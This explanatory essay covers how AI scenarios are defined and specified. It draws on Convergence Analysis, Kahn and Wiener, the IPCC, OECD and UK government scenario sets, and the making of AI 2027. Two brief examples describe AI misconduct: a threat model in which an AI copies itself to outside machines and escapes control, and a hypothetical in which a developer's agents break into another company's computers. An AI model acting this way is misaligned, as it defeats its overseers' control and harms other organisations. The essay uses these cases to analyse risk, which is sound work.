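# AI scenarios: what they are and how precisely to specify them

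## What an AI scenario is and what makes one precise

An AI scenario describes one way artificial intelligence might develop and come into use, including what happens to society along the way. Researchers, companies and governments write scenarios because they have to plan for AI without knowing how it will develop. Scenarios vary widely in how detailed they are. AI 2027, published in 2025, describes events month by month and then splits into two alternative endings. The UK government has produced a handful of contrasting scenarios for 2030, and some scenarios in the research literature are only one line long.

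Scenario planning is older than the concern with AI. Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with close ties to the military, began planning with scenarios in the 1950s. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn used them to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes in a nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union. The RAND analysts took the word from film and theatre, where it means a brief sketch with only enough detail to convey the plot and the characters, as the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* explains. Corporate planners and climate researchers later took up the method but never settled on a definition. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) finds that scholars of the subject admit their confusion about the term, and traces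 the complaint back to 1991.

### The definition and its parts

The clearest definition of an AI scenario comes from *AI Clarity*, a 2024 research agenda by Justin Bullock, Corin Katzke, Zershaaneh Qureshi and David Kristoffersson of Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI safety and governance. *AI Clarity* defines an AI scenario as "a possible pathway of AI development and deployment, encompassing both technical and societal aspects". An author may specify a scenario very precisely or very broadly. The agenda's example of a precise scenario is a particular route to transformative AI, with an account of each year and every key juncture. Its example of a broad one is "transformative AI is reached through comprehensive AI services", which refers to the engineer Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI may come as a wide range of separate services rather than as one artificial mind.

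Under this definition, a scenario only has to be possible. It need not be likely, and its author need not believe it, but its parts must be consistent with one another. For example, a treaty could not shut down half the world's AI chips in 2028 and leave developers using ten times as much computing power in 2029, with no new chips in between. No reader can plan for a scenario that could not happen. Other definitions also require plausibility. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program argues that anyone who uses a scenario for serious planning must think it likely enough to justify the effort of studying it. Bullock and his co-authors leave that judgment to a later stage, when researchers weigh the scenarios they have collected.

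A pathway is a sequence of linked events over time, rather than a description of one end state. A list of dated headlines with no links between them is only a chronology. Even the agenda's one-line case contains a link, because the words "reached through" connect an outcome to a route.

Development and deployment are separate because a technology can exist for years before it changes much. Another post from Convergence Analysis sets out the stages. A developer gathers data, trains a system, adjusts it and releases it, first to a few users and then widely. Other firms build applications on it, organisations adopt them, and eventually people work differently. Society is therefore transformed some time after someone develops transformative AI, and the length of the gap depends on the kind of AI. If the AI is a set of services, the gap depends on how quickly people adopt them. The post argues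 that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about powerful agents that pursue their own goals, and that the gap would then depend on the agents' goals and abilities.

"Technical" covers capabilities, training methods and chips, and "societal" covers firms, laws, jobs and international relations. The agenda does not specify how much of each a scenario needs. Its broad example refers to society only through the word "transformative".

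Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Convergence Analysis post uses it as a milestone instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or surpasses people across all cognitive tasks. AI could transform society without reaching AGI. For example, a narrow system might remake energy production, or a totalitarian state might use AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule permanent.

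The same post defines transformative AI as AI that *causes* significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. It also reports a definition from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, under which the AI *would* bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. A system can meet Epoch's definition on the day its developer finishes it, but it meets the first definition only after society has changed. Two authors who both write "transformative AI in 2031" may therefore have timelines in mind that are years apart, so a precise scenario has to state which definition it uses.

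### Older definitions of scenario and pathway

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave the classic definition in *The Year 2000* (1967), in a passage also available separately as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They describe scenarios as attempts to set out, in some detail, a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation the author has in mind. Like the Convergence definition, theirs involves an ordered series of events that leads to an outcome, but it also requires detail. "Transformative AI is reached through comprehensive AI services" would not meet their definition, because it doesn't describe a sequence of events in any detail. Bullock and his co-authors accept it as a scenario and leave the level of detail up to the author.

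Kahn and Wiener also include plausibility, which they call a great virtue in a scenario, but they warn analysts against considering only the most plausible or conventional cases, because history often takes turns that observers would have found implausible beforehand. This is a good reason to start with possible scenarios, as the Convergence definition does, and sort them afterwards.

In the early 1970s Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell adapted Kahn's method for business planning. Wilson's team drew up four futures for the American consumer market in 1980, and Wack's team drew up two for the international oil business to the year 2000. Millett points out that both men changed the meaning of "scenario" from a sequence of events running from the present into the future to a future state, however the world might reach it. Many of the disagreements about what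 counts as a scenario go back to this change.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "scenario" and "pathway" separately in its glossary, *AR6 WGIII Annex I*. A scenario is a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. A pathway is the evolution of natural or human systems over time towards a future state. Roughly, a pathway is the course of events that a scenario describes. The glossary does not apply this distinction strictly, since it counts sets of scenarios among its pathway concepts and defines the Representative Concentration Pathways, a well-known group of greenhouse-gas trajectories, as scenarios.

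One of these trajectories, RCP2.6, shows why a scenario should describe the path as well as the endpoint. It tracks radiative forcing, which measures how far factors such as greenhouse gases disturb the planet's energy balance. Forcing peaks at about 3 watts per square metre and then falls to 2.6 by 2100. If it instead climbed slowly to 2.6 and stopped there, the figure for 2100 would be the same, but conditions during the century would be different. Similarly, a society could reach widespread automation with or without a banking crisis along the way, and the difference would matter to the people living through it.

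The Convergence definition merges the two IPCC terms by making a scenario a kind of pathway. This is harmless for most purposes, but the distinction is useful when discussing precision, because many courses of events can fit one description.

### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. "There is a 30 per cent chance that an AI system will pass this examination before 2030" is a forecast, and anyone can check in 2030 whether one did. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the target of a forecast commonly has to be clear enough to evaluate without ambiguity. A scenario only describes what could happen, so it is not wrong if the events never occur. The IPCC glossary states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues place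 scenario analysis outside both main classes of forecasting technique, the statistical and the judgmental.

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program adds some typical characteristics of scenarios. They describe many features of the future at once but leave a good deal out. They usually come in groups, most often of three or four, and scenario writers claim less confidence in them than forecasters do in forecasts. None of these characteristics is essential, as the report says, and a single long scenario written on its own still counts as one.

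Millett draws on more than a hundred scenario projects to argue that scenarios can count as forecasts, provided "forecast" covers any considered expectation about the future. He also thinks planners should often attach probabilities to them. Teams and executives say they treat all their scenarios equally, but in his experience they drift towards the ones they find interesting or want to come true. Assigning probabilities, he argues, makes them consider the likely ones as well.

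This argument is mostly about how to use scenarios, and it doesn't undermine the distinction between scenarios and forecasts. The same story can be either, depending on what its author claims about it. An author who offers the story as one possibility has written a scenario. If the author adds that it has a one-in-five chance of coming true, they have also made a forecast, which readers can later hold against them.

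In another post for Convergence Analysis, Katzke explains why AI researchers should want scenarios as well as forecasts. Forecasters like to start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but there have been no earlier transitions to transformative AI to count. He also cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months without converging. He proposes scenario planning, which means judging strategies by how they would do in several plausible futures. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, someone still has to estimate which scenarios are more likely, but planners then know which estimate is worth making.

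### Borderline cases

A bare date, such as "AGI arrives in 2032", is not a scenario under the Convergence definition, because it gives no route to AGI and nothing about what people do with it afterwards. Katzke's own usage is looser. He writes that scenarios can be combinations of parameters set to particular values, and his simplest example is a set of three futures from the economist Anton Korinek: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years and AGI in about five. If the timing of AGI is the only parameter, a bare date would seem to qualify. The stricter reading is better, because otherwise "scenario" becomes another word for "assumption". An author can turn a date into a scenario by describing how the world gets there and what follows.

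A trend line for a benchmark, which is a standard test of AI systems, extends over time but is not a scenario, because it follows one quantity, contains no events and leaves society out. In the IPCC's vocabulary it is a projection, a potential future course of a quantity that depends on stated assumptions. Projections can be accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), extended a line through the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. The line did not show who would build the program or what would change when it won. Trends can still serve as raw material for scenarios. Kahn and Wiener, in their essay in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), project variables such as population, literacy and national product to make a "surprise-free"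 projection, one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. They describe a "standard world" based on that projection and several variations on that world.

A picture of an end state is the hardest case to classify. "In 2040 AI services do nearly all office work, and most people live on a public dividend" covers technology and society, and Wack would have recognised it as a scenario. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program also allows for scenarios that give a snapshot of the future without explaining how it came about. However, *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario techniques, lists calling every alternative future a scenario among the field's confusions, and suggests a narrower definition that covers only stories. Hughes, who reviewed how scholars classify scenarios, reports that most of them take a scenario to be a succession of events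 and not an isolated vision. The snapshot does not meet the Convergence definition because it has no pathway. An author can add one by backcasting, which means starting from the future state and working out what would have to happen between now and then.

A threat model counts as a scenario if it describes the path to the catastrophe. Katzke uses the term for a description of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, permanent disempowerment or lasting dystopia) together with the "proximal pathway" to it. "A developer gives an AI system control of its computer network, the system copies itself to outside machines, and people never regain control" is a short scenario. The label "rogue AI" is not a scenario, because it names a kind of danger without giving any path to it. Many lists of AI risks consist of such labels (malicious use, AI race, organisational risks). Because the pathway need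 only be "proximal", a threat model may cover only the last steps before the catastrophe and leave out how society came to be so exposed, in which case it is a scenario that starts late.

The counterpart is a theory of victory, which describes how the world avoids existential catastrophe. It counts as a scenario on the same condition. "Governments should agree on strict safety standards" is a recommendation, while "After a serious accident, the leading AI states agree on safety standards and inspect each other's laboratories" is a brief scenario. Authors choose theories of victory because they want them to come true, so readers should check that each step could happen.

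Where such a story ends also matters, because one that stops on the day somebody deploys a safe system may leave out most of the danger. Katzke asks that a theory of victory be sustainable, meaning that the risk keeps falling. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37 per cent (0.99^100).

### What precision means

Bullock and his co-authors call their broad case a more general scenario "(or set of scenarios)". Their wording suggests a useful way to think about precision, which is to treat every scenario as the set of all histories that fit it.

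Let *H* be the set of all complete histories of the world from now until 2040, each of which settles every fact. A scenario consists of some statements, *d*₁ to *dₙ*. It picks out the set *S* of histories in *H* in which all those statements are true. If the author adds a statement *dₙ*₊₁, some of the histories in *S* may not fit it, and they drop out. The new set *S′* lies inside the old one:

*S′* = {*h* in *S* : *dₙ*₊₁ is true in *h*}, so *S′* ⊆ *S*.

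One scenario is more precise than another when the set of futures it allows lies strictly inside the other's. A one-line scenario allows an enormous set, which makes it a scenario family. A month-by-month story allows far fewer futures, but still more than one, because no story specifies every detail. A more precise scenario can never be more probable than the less precise one, because the less precise one includes every future it allows.

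Adding a sentence to a scenario doesn't always make it more precise. If a scenario already includes a company training a very large model, adding that the company used a lot of electricity rules out almost no histories. Adding an "or" can make a scenario less precise, because "the law passes in 2028 or 2029" allows more histories than "the law passes in 2028". Many pairs of scenarios can't be ranked by overall precision. If one is exact about dates and vague about companies, and the other is exact about companies and vague about dates, neither set of histories contains the other. So it is better to ask in what respect a scenario is precise, and there are at least five.

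The most visible way in which scenarios differ in precision is the time step, which may be decades, years or weeks. Scenarios also differ in how many features of the world they specify. One may cover only AI capabilities, while another adds chip supply, employment, elections and the law. The same feature can also be described more or less exactly, as with "62 per cent of firms" and "most firms". Naming actors adds precision too. "A leading laboratory" could be any of several, and naming one rules out every history in which another takes its place. Kahn and Wiener considered it a strength of scenarios that they can include the influence of individual political figures, which abstract analysis tends to leave out.

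Causal links are easy to overlook because two scenarios can contain the same events and differ only in why they happen. Suppose AI companies slow down in 2029, in one scenario because a new law forces them to and in the other because they run short of electricity. A government deciding whether to pass the law would draw opposite conclusions from the two scenarios.

A scenario can be precise in some of these respects and vague in others. RCP2.6 gives exact numbers but names no actors. A crisis story of the kind Kahn wrote might name heads of government and describe events hour by hour with almost no numbers. An author can also specify the opening precisely but leave the ending open by including a branch point, a moment from which the story continues in more than one way.

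A scenario's precision is separate from its accuracy. Precision depends on how small a set of futures the scenario allows, which a reader can judge as soon as it is written. Accuracy depends on whether actual events fall inside that set, or at least close to it, which can only be judged later. "AGI arrives at noon on 14 March 2031" is extremely precise and almost certainly wrong, while "AI will affect the economy" is safe and nearly useless. One wrong date would make a detailed scenario false, so asking how far off it was and whether the error matters is more useful than calling it true or false. Kahn and Wiener remark that for some purposes mistakes in particulars may be of secondary importance.

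In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler looked back at his own forecast-like account of AI after four years. He judged that his abstract model of how AI develops fitted reality quite well, although systems built on large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. Drexler was judging his own work, and an abstract model has fewer ways to be wrong, but his example shows that a broad description can hold up even when the details its author had in mind turn out to be wrong.

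### One scenario at four levels of detail

The agenda's broad case can serve as a worked example. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the complaint that studies of superintelligence usually assume a single rational agent with goals, although the AI systems people actually build look quite different. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, give the alternative. AI systems come from research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it, and better tools then produce better tools. The result is a stock of services comprehensive enough to cover nearly everything people want done, including making new services. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that agents still exist in this picture, as useful products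 among others.

Everything below the first level is invented for the sake of illustration.

**One sentence.** *Transformative AI arrives as a growing range of separate AI services, which increasingly automated research produces, and not as a single general agent.*

This rules out every history in which transformative AI never arrives or a single self-directed system transforms the world, but little else. Transformative AI could arrive in 2029 or 2090. One company or thousands could own the services, and the result could be prosperity, mass unemployment or a dictatorship.

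The next version keeps the sentence and specifies values for five strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy is best.

| Parameter | Value | Histories that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of transformative AI | In 2031, when AI services do half of the paid tasks that Americans did in 2026 | Arrival in any other year |
| Pace | Steady progress over several years | A leap to transformative AI within a few months |
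| Developers | Five to ten firms of similar strength, in at least two countries | One firm or one state far ahead of the rest |
| Adoption | About two years from the first sale of a service to its use in most large firms | Adoption within weeks, or a delay of ten years |
| Regulation | Licences for services in finance, health and energy, with no treaty to limit development | A worldwide halt, or no licences at all |

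The set is now far smaller, and anyone can test a policy against it. The table alone would be a scenario by Katzke's looser definition, but Kahn and Wiener would object that it has no sequence of events. It doesn't show whether the licences come before or after the services, or why there is a two-year delay.

**A five-year outline.** An outline supplies the order and the reasons.

- 2027: The leading developers hand most of the work of designing, training and testing new services to AI. A new specialised service becomes much cheaper to build.
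- 2028: Because services are cheap to build, suppliers offer one for almost every kind of office task. Large firms hold back, because insurers refuse to cover the losses when one service acts on another's mistake.
- 2029: A mistake of this kind freezes payments at several European banks for two days. The European Union responds with compulsory licences for AI services in finance, health and energy. Insurers begin to cover licensed services.
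- 2030: The United States introduces a similar licence. Most large firms, now able to insure themselves, adopt AI services across their offices, and office employment falls sharply.
- 2031: AI services do half of the paid tasks that Americans did in 2026. Governments rewrite tax and welfare laws that depended on wages.

The outline rules out many histories that fit every row of the table. These include histories in which lawmakers bring in licences before anything goes wrong, firms hold back because their staff resist and not because they lack insurance, or office employment collapses in 2028. The outline still does not specify which banks, which month or how many jobs.

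**One year by quarter.** The year 2029 can take more detail.

- First quarter: 40 per cent of large banks in the euro area match their payments with AI services from the same two suppliers. Each supplier tests its own service thoroughly. Nobody tests the two together.
- Second quarter: On 14 May one supplier changes the label that its service puts on disputed payments. The other supplier's service treats the new label as an order to hold the money. Eleven banks, most of them in Frankfurt and Milan, freeze 40 million payments for two days, and the European Central Bank lends them €90 billion.
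- Third quarter: The European Commission proposes the licence in July. The share of large banks using the services drops to 25 per cent.
- Fourth quarter: The European Parliament and the member states adopt the licence in November. Insurers at Lloyd's of London offer the first cover for licensed services in December, and the share of banks recovers to 45 per cent.

This excludes a freeze in February, a freeze confined to Spanish banks and a freeze that starts when one service gets an amount wrong and another acts on it, all of which the outline allowed. Some details are more useful than others. Moving the accident from May to June would change nothing of interest, but the account of what went wrong is useful. The outline needed only "a mistake", while for the quarterly version the author had to decide how two services that each pass their own tests might fail together, and a regulator can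 use the answer. Kahn and Wiener had this in mind when they wrote that scenarios force the analyst to deal with details and dynamics that are easy to avoid in the abstract.

The quarterly account is more precise than the outline only if the author keeps the other four years unchanged. On its own, it describes European banking in 2029 in detail but doesn't specify whether transformative AI ever arrives.

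## Whether a scenario must describe society as well as technology

Under the Convergence definition, a scenario must cover both technology and society. Some organisations deliberately leave out most of the social part. Their scenarios differ only in how capable AI becomes, and they work out the effects on jobs, laws and governments separately or leave them to the reader. Critics reply that a technology's effects depend heavily on the society that receives it, so describing the technology alone is of little use to planners.

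### Scenarios that differ only in capability

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, published a thorough example, the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It divides possible futures into four "scenario classes" by how fast the most advanced AI systems improve.

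The paper describes each class in words and with two kinds of numbers. The first is a rating from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, on each of nine indicators, from language and creativity to robotic intelligence. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The second is the length of task that AI can complete in more than half of attempts, measured by how long a human expert would need.

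| Class | What AI systems do in 2030 | Indicator levels | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with detailed prompting and checking | 2 to 3 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with human review of important decisions | 2 to 4 | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month, within broad instructions | 3 to 4 | 24 days |
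| Progress accelerates | Nearly all cognitive work at or above human level, although most robots still lag behind people | 4 to 5 | Over a month |

The task lengths come from simple assumptions about a trend. In the data that would have been available to Hobbs and his co-authors, the length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling every seven months.

 

The stalling class allows one more doubling, from two hours to four. If the length instead doubles every seven months for the 57 months or so to mid-2030, two hours becomes about 560 hours, which matches the paper's 24 days if those are 24-hour days. If each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, two hours becomes only about 50. If each takes 10 per cent less time, two hours becomes over 100,000, and after 70 months the length would be infinite. The infinite figure shouldn't be taken literally, but small differences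 in speed can separate the classes widely within five years.

Hobbs and colleagues call all four classes plausible because the evidence about the causes of progress is mixed. Larger training runs have driven most of the gains so far, and progress could continue this way, since one estimate suggests that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. However, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has needed about a hundred times more computing power than the last, so investors have to keep paying, and the gains may shrink. Developers also train models to reason by rewarding correct answers. This works best in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and it may not carry over to other work.

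Progress would stall completely only if better algorithms also stopped appearing. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on how much AI speeds up its own development. In one set of trials, coding assistants helped developers complete 26 per cent more tasks. In another trial, they slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent, although the developers believed they were working faster. The experts the OECD team consulted mostly expected something between the slowing and continuing classes, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

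The paper calls every class plausible because the evidence is too weak to rule any out, but this doesn't show that each deserves equal attention. Its evidence also stops in October 2025. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a measurement by METR, a group that tests AI systems, of about 12 hours for software tasks in February 2026. That is three times the length in the stalling class. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper describes.

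The OECD paper treats society mainly as a possible cause of faster or slower progress. Public caution or a fall in investment could cause a stall, for example. But a stall with technical causes could coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance, so a reader can't infer what society is like from the scenario's class. The paper gives more attention to variation within the technology. In a "Digital-Only AI" variant of continued progress, AI does a month of office work but remains poor at physical tasks.

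*Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook for European decision-makers from Germany's appliedAI Institute, sets out three projections for the next 36 months: Plateau, Continued Pace and Accelerated. They differ only in how fast AI becomes more capable and reliable. The institute says these are not full scenarios, and its use of "projection" fits the IPCC's.

The institute's main reason is that people can respond to the same capabilities in different ways. Regulation and adoption therefore shape what happens within each projection but do not define the projection. This lets a planner look for measures that make sense at any speed. The institute lists 19 of these, and 12 others that depend on which projection comes true. Its projections stop at three years because it thinks the feedback between capabilities, investment and institutions becomes too hard to disentangle after that.

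It also considers only causes that are uncertain, affect the speed of progress and leave signs that people can monitor. It excludes regulation because the institute holds that regulation affects how people deploy and govern AI, not the underlying advance. It also excludes data-centre construction because companies have already made most of the decisions that will matter within three years.

### The argument from atomic technology

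*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, a 2024 University of Turku preprint by Virmajoki and Laakkonen, argues that nobody can understand the impact of AI by looking at the technology alone. The argument starts from a thought experiment about the atomic bomb.

The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The bomb arrived at the end of a world war and soon became part of a contest between two blocs. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the science had been ready in the early 1930s. The bomb would have arrived during the Great Depression, as extremist movements grew, Germany prepared to rearm and Japan expanded in Asia. Countries might have fought short, devastating nuclear wars, or fear of the weapon might have prevented the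 Second World War. They do not claim to know which, but they argue that the same weapon would have had very different effects a decade earlier.

In a proposed "dual approach", planners write one set of scenarios for AI technology and another for the setting it might enter, which can be anything from the whole world to a small team. They then "inject" each AI scenario into each setting. Four AI scenarios and three settings would give twelve combinations to examine.

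The thought experiment is persuasive about effects, but it cannot supply evidence about events that never happened. Virmajoki and Laakkonen acknowledge that critics regard such histories as speculation, and reply that careful authors can keep the speculation under control. Moving the bomb to 1932 also means imagining a different reason for building it, because wartime fear of a German bomb helped to produce the American one. The dual approach has the same weakness if planners treat AI as something that comes from outside society. The approach also still needs scenarios of the technology on its own, so work like the OECD's is useful to it.

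### Capability and its spread through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a related argument from economic history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods and capabilities from developing useful products, and both from the adoption and spread of those products through the economy. Each stage moves at its own pace. A laboratory can improve a model in months, while a hospital that wants to use it may have to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to electric power, which took decades to raise factory productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

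On this view, a scenario that gives only the date of a new capability leaves out the stage at which most people would notice it. The view is weak in assuming that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. This growth shows that some kinds of adoption can happen quickly, though it doesn't measure how much users' work has changed.

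The appliedAI Institute accepts most of this. It uses the term "execution gap" for the difference between what AI can do and what organisations achieve with it, and expects this gap to be central to outcomes in all three projections. Large public-sector IT purchases, for example, often take 12 to 24 months, which is a third to two-thirds of a three-year outlook. The institute also expects competition to force some firms to adopt AI faster than they would like. Both sides therefore agree that society matters, but they disagree about whether it should help define a scenario or be considered afterwards, when working out the scenario's consequences.

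### One capability trajectory, two economies

Two of the UK government's scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, are a good test of whether a scenario must describe society as well as technology. They belong to a set of five, published in June 2026, that the Government Office for Science built from six critical uncertainties. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

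| Uncertainty | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and access (5 = many competing developers) | 3 | 1 |
| Security (5 = safe and well controlled) | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption (5 = used throughout the economy) | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement (5 = mostly replaces workers) | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation (5 = shared standards) | 5 | 1 |

The two scenarios describe AI capability in almost the same words. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, writes all code and completes work that could take an experienced person a month or longer. Both would fall within the OECD's class of continued progress.

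In the Augmented Growth scenario, laws, social expectations and shortages of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, which gives the labour market time to adapt. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. Unemployment remains stable, real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s, and the economy could expand by up to a third over the 2030s.

In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, and an AI replacement costs much less than a worker. Most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment reaches recession levels. People who have lost their jobs or taken pay cuts spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that advanced AI was expected to bring. Much of the profit goes overseas.

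A scenario that described only AI capability would leave out all of this. A finance ministry that knew only that AI could do a month's work by 2030 could not tell whether to expect higher wages to tax, or lower tax revenue and a larger welfare bill. A competition authority would not know whether it faced several suppliers or two. Neither could assume that more capable AI means more job losses, because another scenario in the set, Open Frontier, scores only 1 for capability but 3 for labour displacement, a higher displacement score than Augmented Growth's.

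The two scenarios were designed to contrast, so comparing them shows that informed people find both economies coherent, but not that either is likely. The technology is also not quite identical. Transformation Economy dates its capabilities from 2029, while Augmented Growth gives only "by 2030", so firms in Transformation Economy may have had longer to replace workers. AI is also cheaper in Transformation Economy because energy and computing power are more plentiful. Some of the difference between the economies therefore comes from cost, which is partly technical but which a measure of capability leaves out.

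The set also lacks a scenario in which few organisations use highly capable AI. These two scenarios and Take-Off, which has the most capable AI, all score at least 4 for adoption. The Government Office for Science says it generally assumed that greater capability would increase adoption, but accepts that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low. A scenario with high capability and low adoption would be a useful addition, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be a reason to write one.

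### How society changes the technology

The comparison so far has covered what society does with a fixed level of AI capability, but society also affects how capable AI becomes. Hobbs and colleagues describe one way this can happen, through investment. If firms profit from adopting AI, investors have reason to pay for larger training runs, while disappointing returns could reduce investment and slow progress. Local decisions also matter. Hobbs and colleagues mention a data-centre project in Chile that stopped temporarily over concerns about its water use.

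A laboratory can also slow itself down. Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have broken into another company's computers, and stops training its latest models for two weeks while it tightens its controls. The pause would be a decision by people at the company, which a forecaster could not predict from a trend line for capabilities.

A two-week pause makes little difference to a three-year projection, but a long halt that covered every developer would make a great deal. The appliedAI Institute excludes regulation from the causes of progress, yet it lists a regulatory halt to frontier development among the events that would prompt new estimates. It also argues that the only plausible route to Plateau is an external shock, such as a major safety incident or a geopolitical disruption. On that reasoning, the probability of Plateau depends largely on events in society. People who estimate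 the projections' chances therefore have to consider society, even if the definitions leave it out.

### What the capability-only view gains

Scenarios that describe only capabilities are easier to compare. The OECD's class of continued progress and the UK's Augmented Growth both involve AI doing tasks that take a person about a month, although different teams wrote them for different purposes. Their descriptions of society are much harder to compare because the teams chose to describe different features. A common measure such as task length also lets readers check the scenarios against new test results, like METR's figure of 12 hours.

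It is easier to assign probabilities to them as well. The probability of a capability level *c* together with a state of society *s* is

P(*c* and *s*) = P(*c*) × P(*s* given *c*).

A capability-only scenario needs only the first term. Three speeds of progress require three probabilities, which must add up to 100 per cent. Allowing two values for each of the other five UK uncertainties gives 96 combinations (3 × 2⁵), and many of those uncertainties affect one another. The Government Office for Science does not estimate likelihoods, and it says that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent.

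Using evidence up to February 2026, the appliedAI Institute gave Plateau a probability of 5 per cent, Continued Pace 50 per cent and Accelerated 45 per cent. It considered Plateau unlikely because progress would have to stop in several areas at once. It gave Accelerated a high probability largely because AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, a leading developer, and might therefore speed up its own improvement.

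These figures are judgments, as the institute says. They rely partly on predictions by the heads of AI companies, who have a commercial interest in optimism about their products. The boundary between "steady" and "compounding" progress is also vague enough that two observers could disagree in 2029 about which projection came true. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, give measurable task lengths but decline to assign probabilities. Attaching probabilities to ranges of task length would produce forecasts that anyone could check.

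Planners whose scenarios must cover society as well as technology can still estimate the two parts separately. Suppose a planner gives continued AI progress a 50 per cent chance and thinks that, if it happens, there is a 60 per cent chance that most workers keep their jobs. The probability of both is 30 per cent. An AI researcher can dispute the first estimate and a labour economist the second without either having to settle the other's question first.

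## The case for one detailed pathway

Separating the technology from its social effects can hide how each influences the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, prefers to cover both in a single story, told in as much detail as he can. He leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, and its *AI 2027* is the fullest example of his approach. He and his co-authors don't expect events to follow their story exactly. Like Kahn and Wiener, they argue that writing out the details raises questions that an author could otherwise avoid.

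### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo first used this method in a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given and asked what would most likely happen in 2023, then did the same for each later year. Working in this order helps an author keep the parts of a scenario consistent. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but in a note that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he admits that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The AI Futures Project considers the post surprisingly successful, despite many errors.

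Always choosing the most likely next step produces a scenario with too few surprises, a drawback that the forecaster Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, described in August 2026 in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview for the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Suppose that each month there is a 3 per cent chance of some drastic event. The most likely version of any one month contains no such event, so an author who always picks it will write a history without any, even though the chance of at least one in two years is about 52 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland said the team tried to avoid making AI 2027 too normal but probably should have included more surprises. However, any particular surprise is improbable, so critics can easily attack it.

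### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and the team published it on 3 April 2025.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in the preface to the PDF edition that they kept asking "what would happen next". They started from the present and wrote one period after another until they reached an ending. They discarded many such drafts and started over each time.

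They also ran tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how the development of AGI might unfold. Their own counts of exercises and reviewers vary. The website's front page lists about 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists more than a dozen exercises in one place and over 30 in another, along with hundreds of reviewers. Some of the exercises may have taken place after the story was finished. The named reviewers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI methods, and Zershaaneh Qureshi, a co-author of *AI Clarity*. These reviewers hold very different views, and they did not necessarily agree with the drafts they read.

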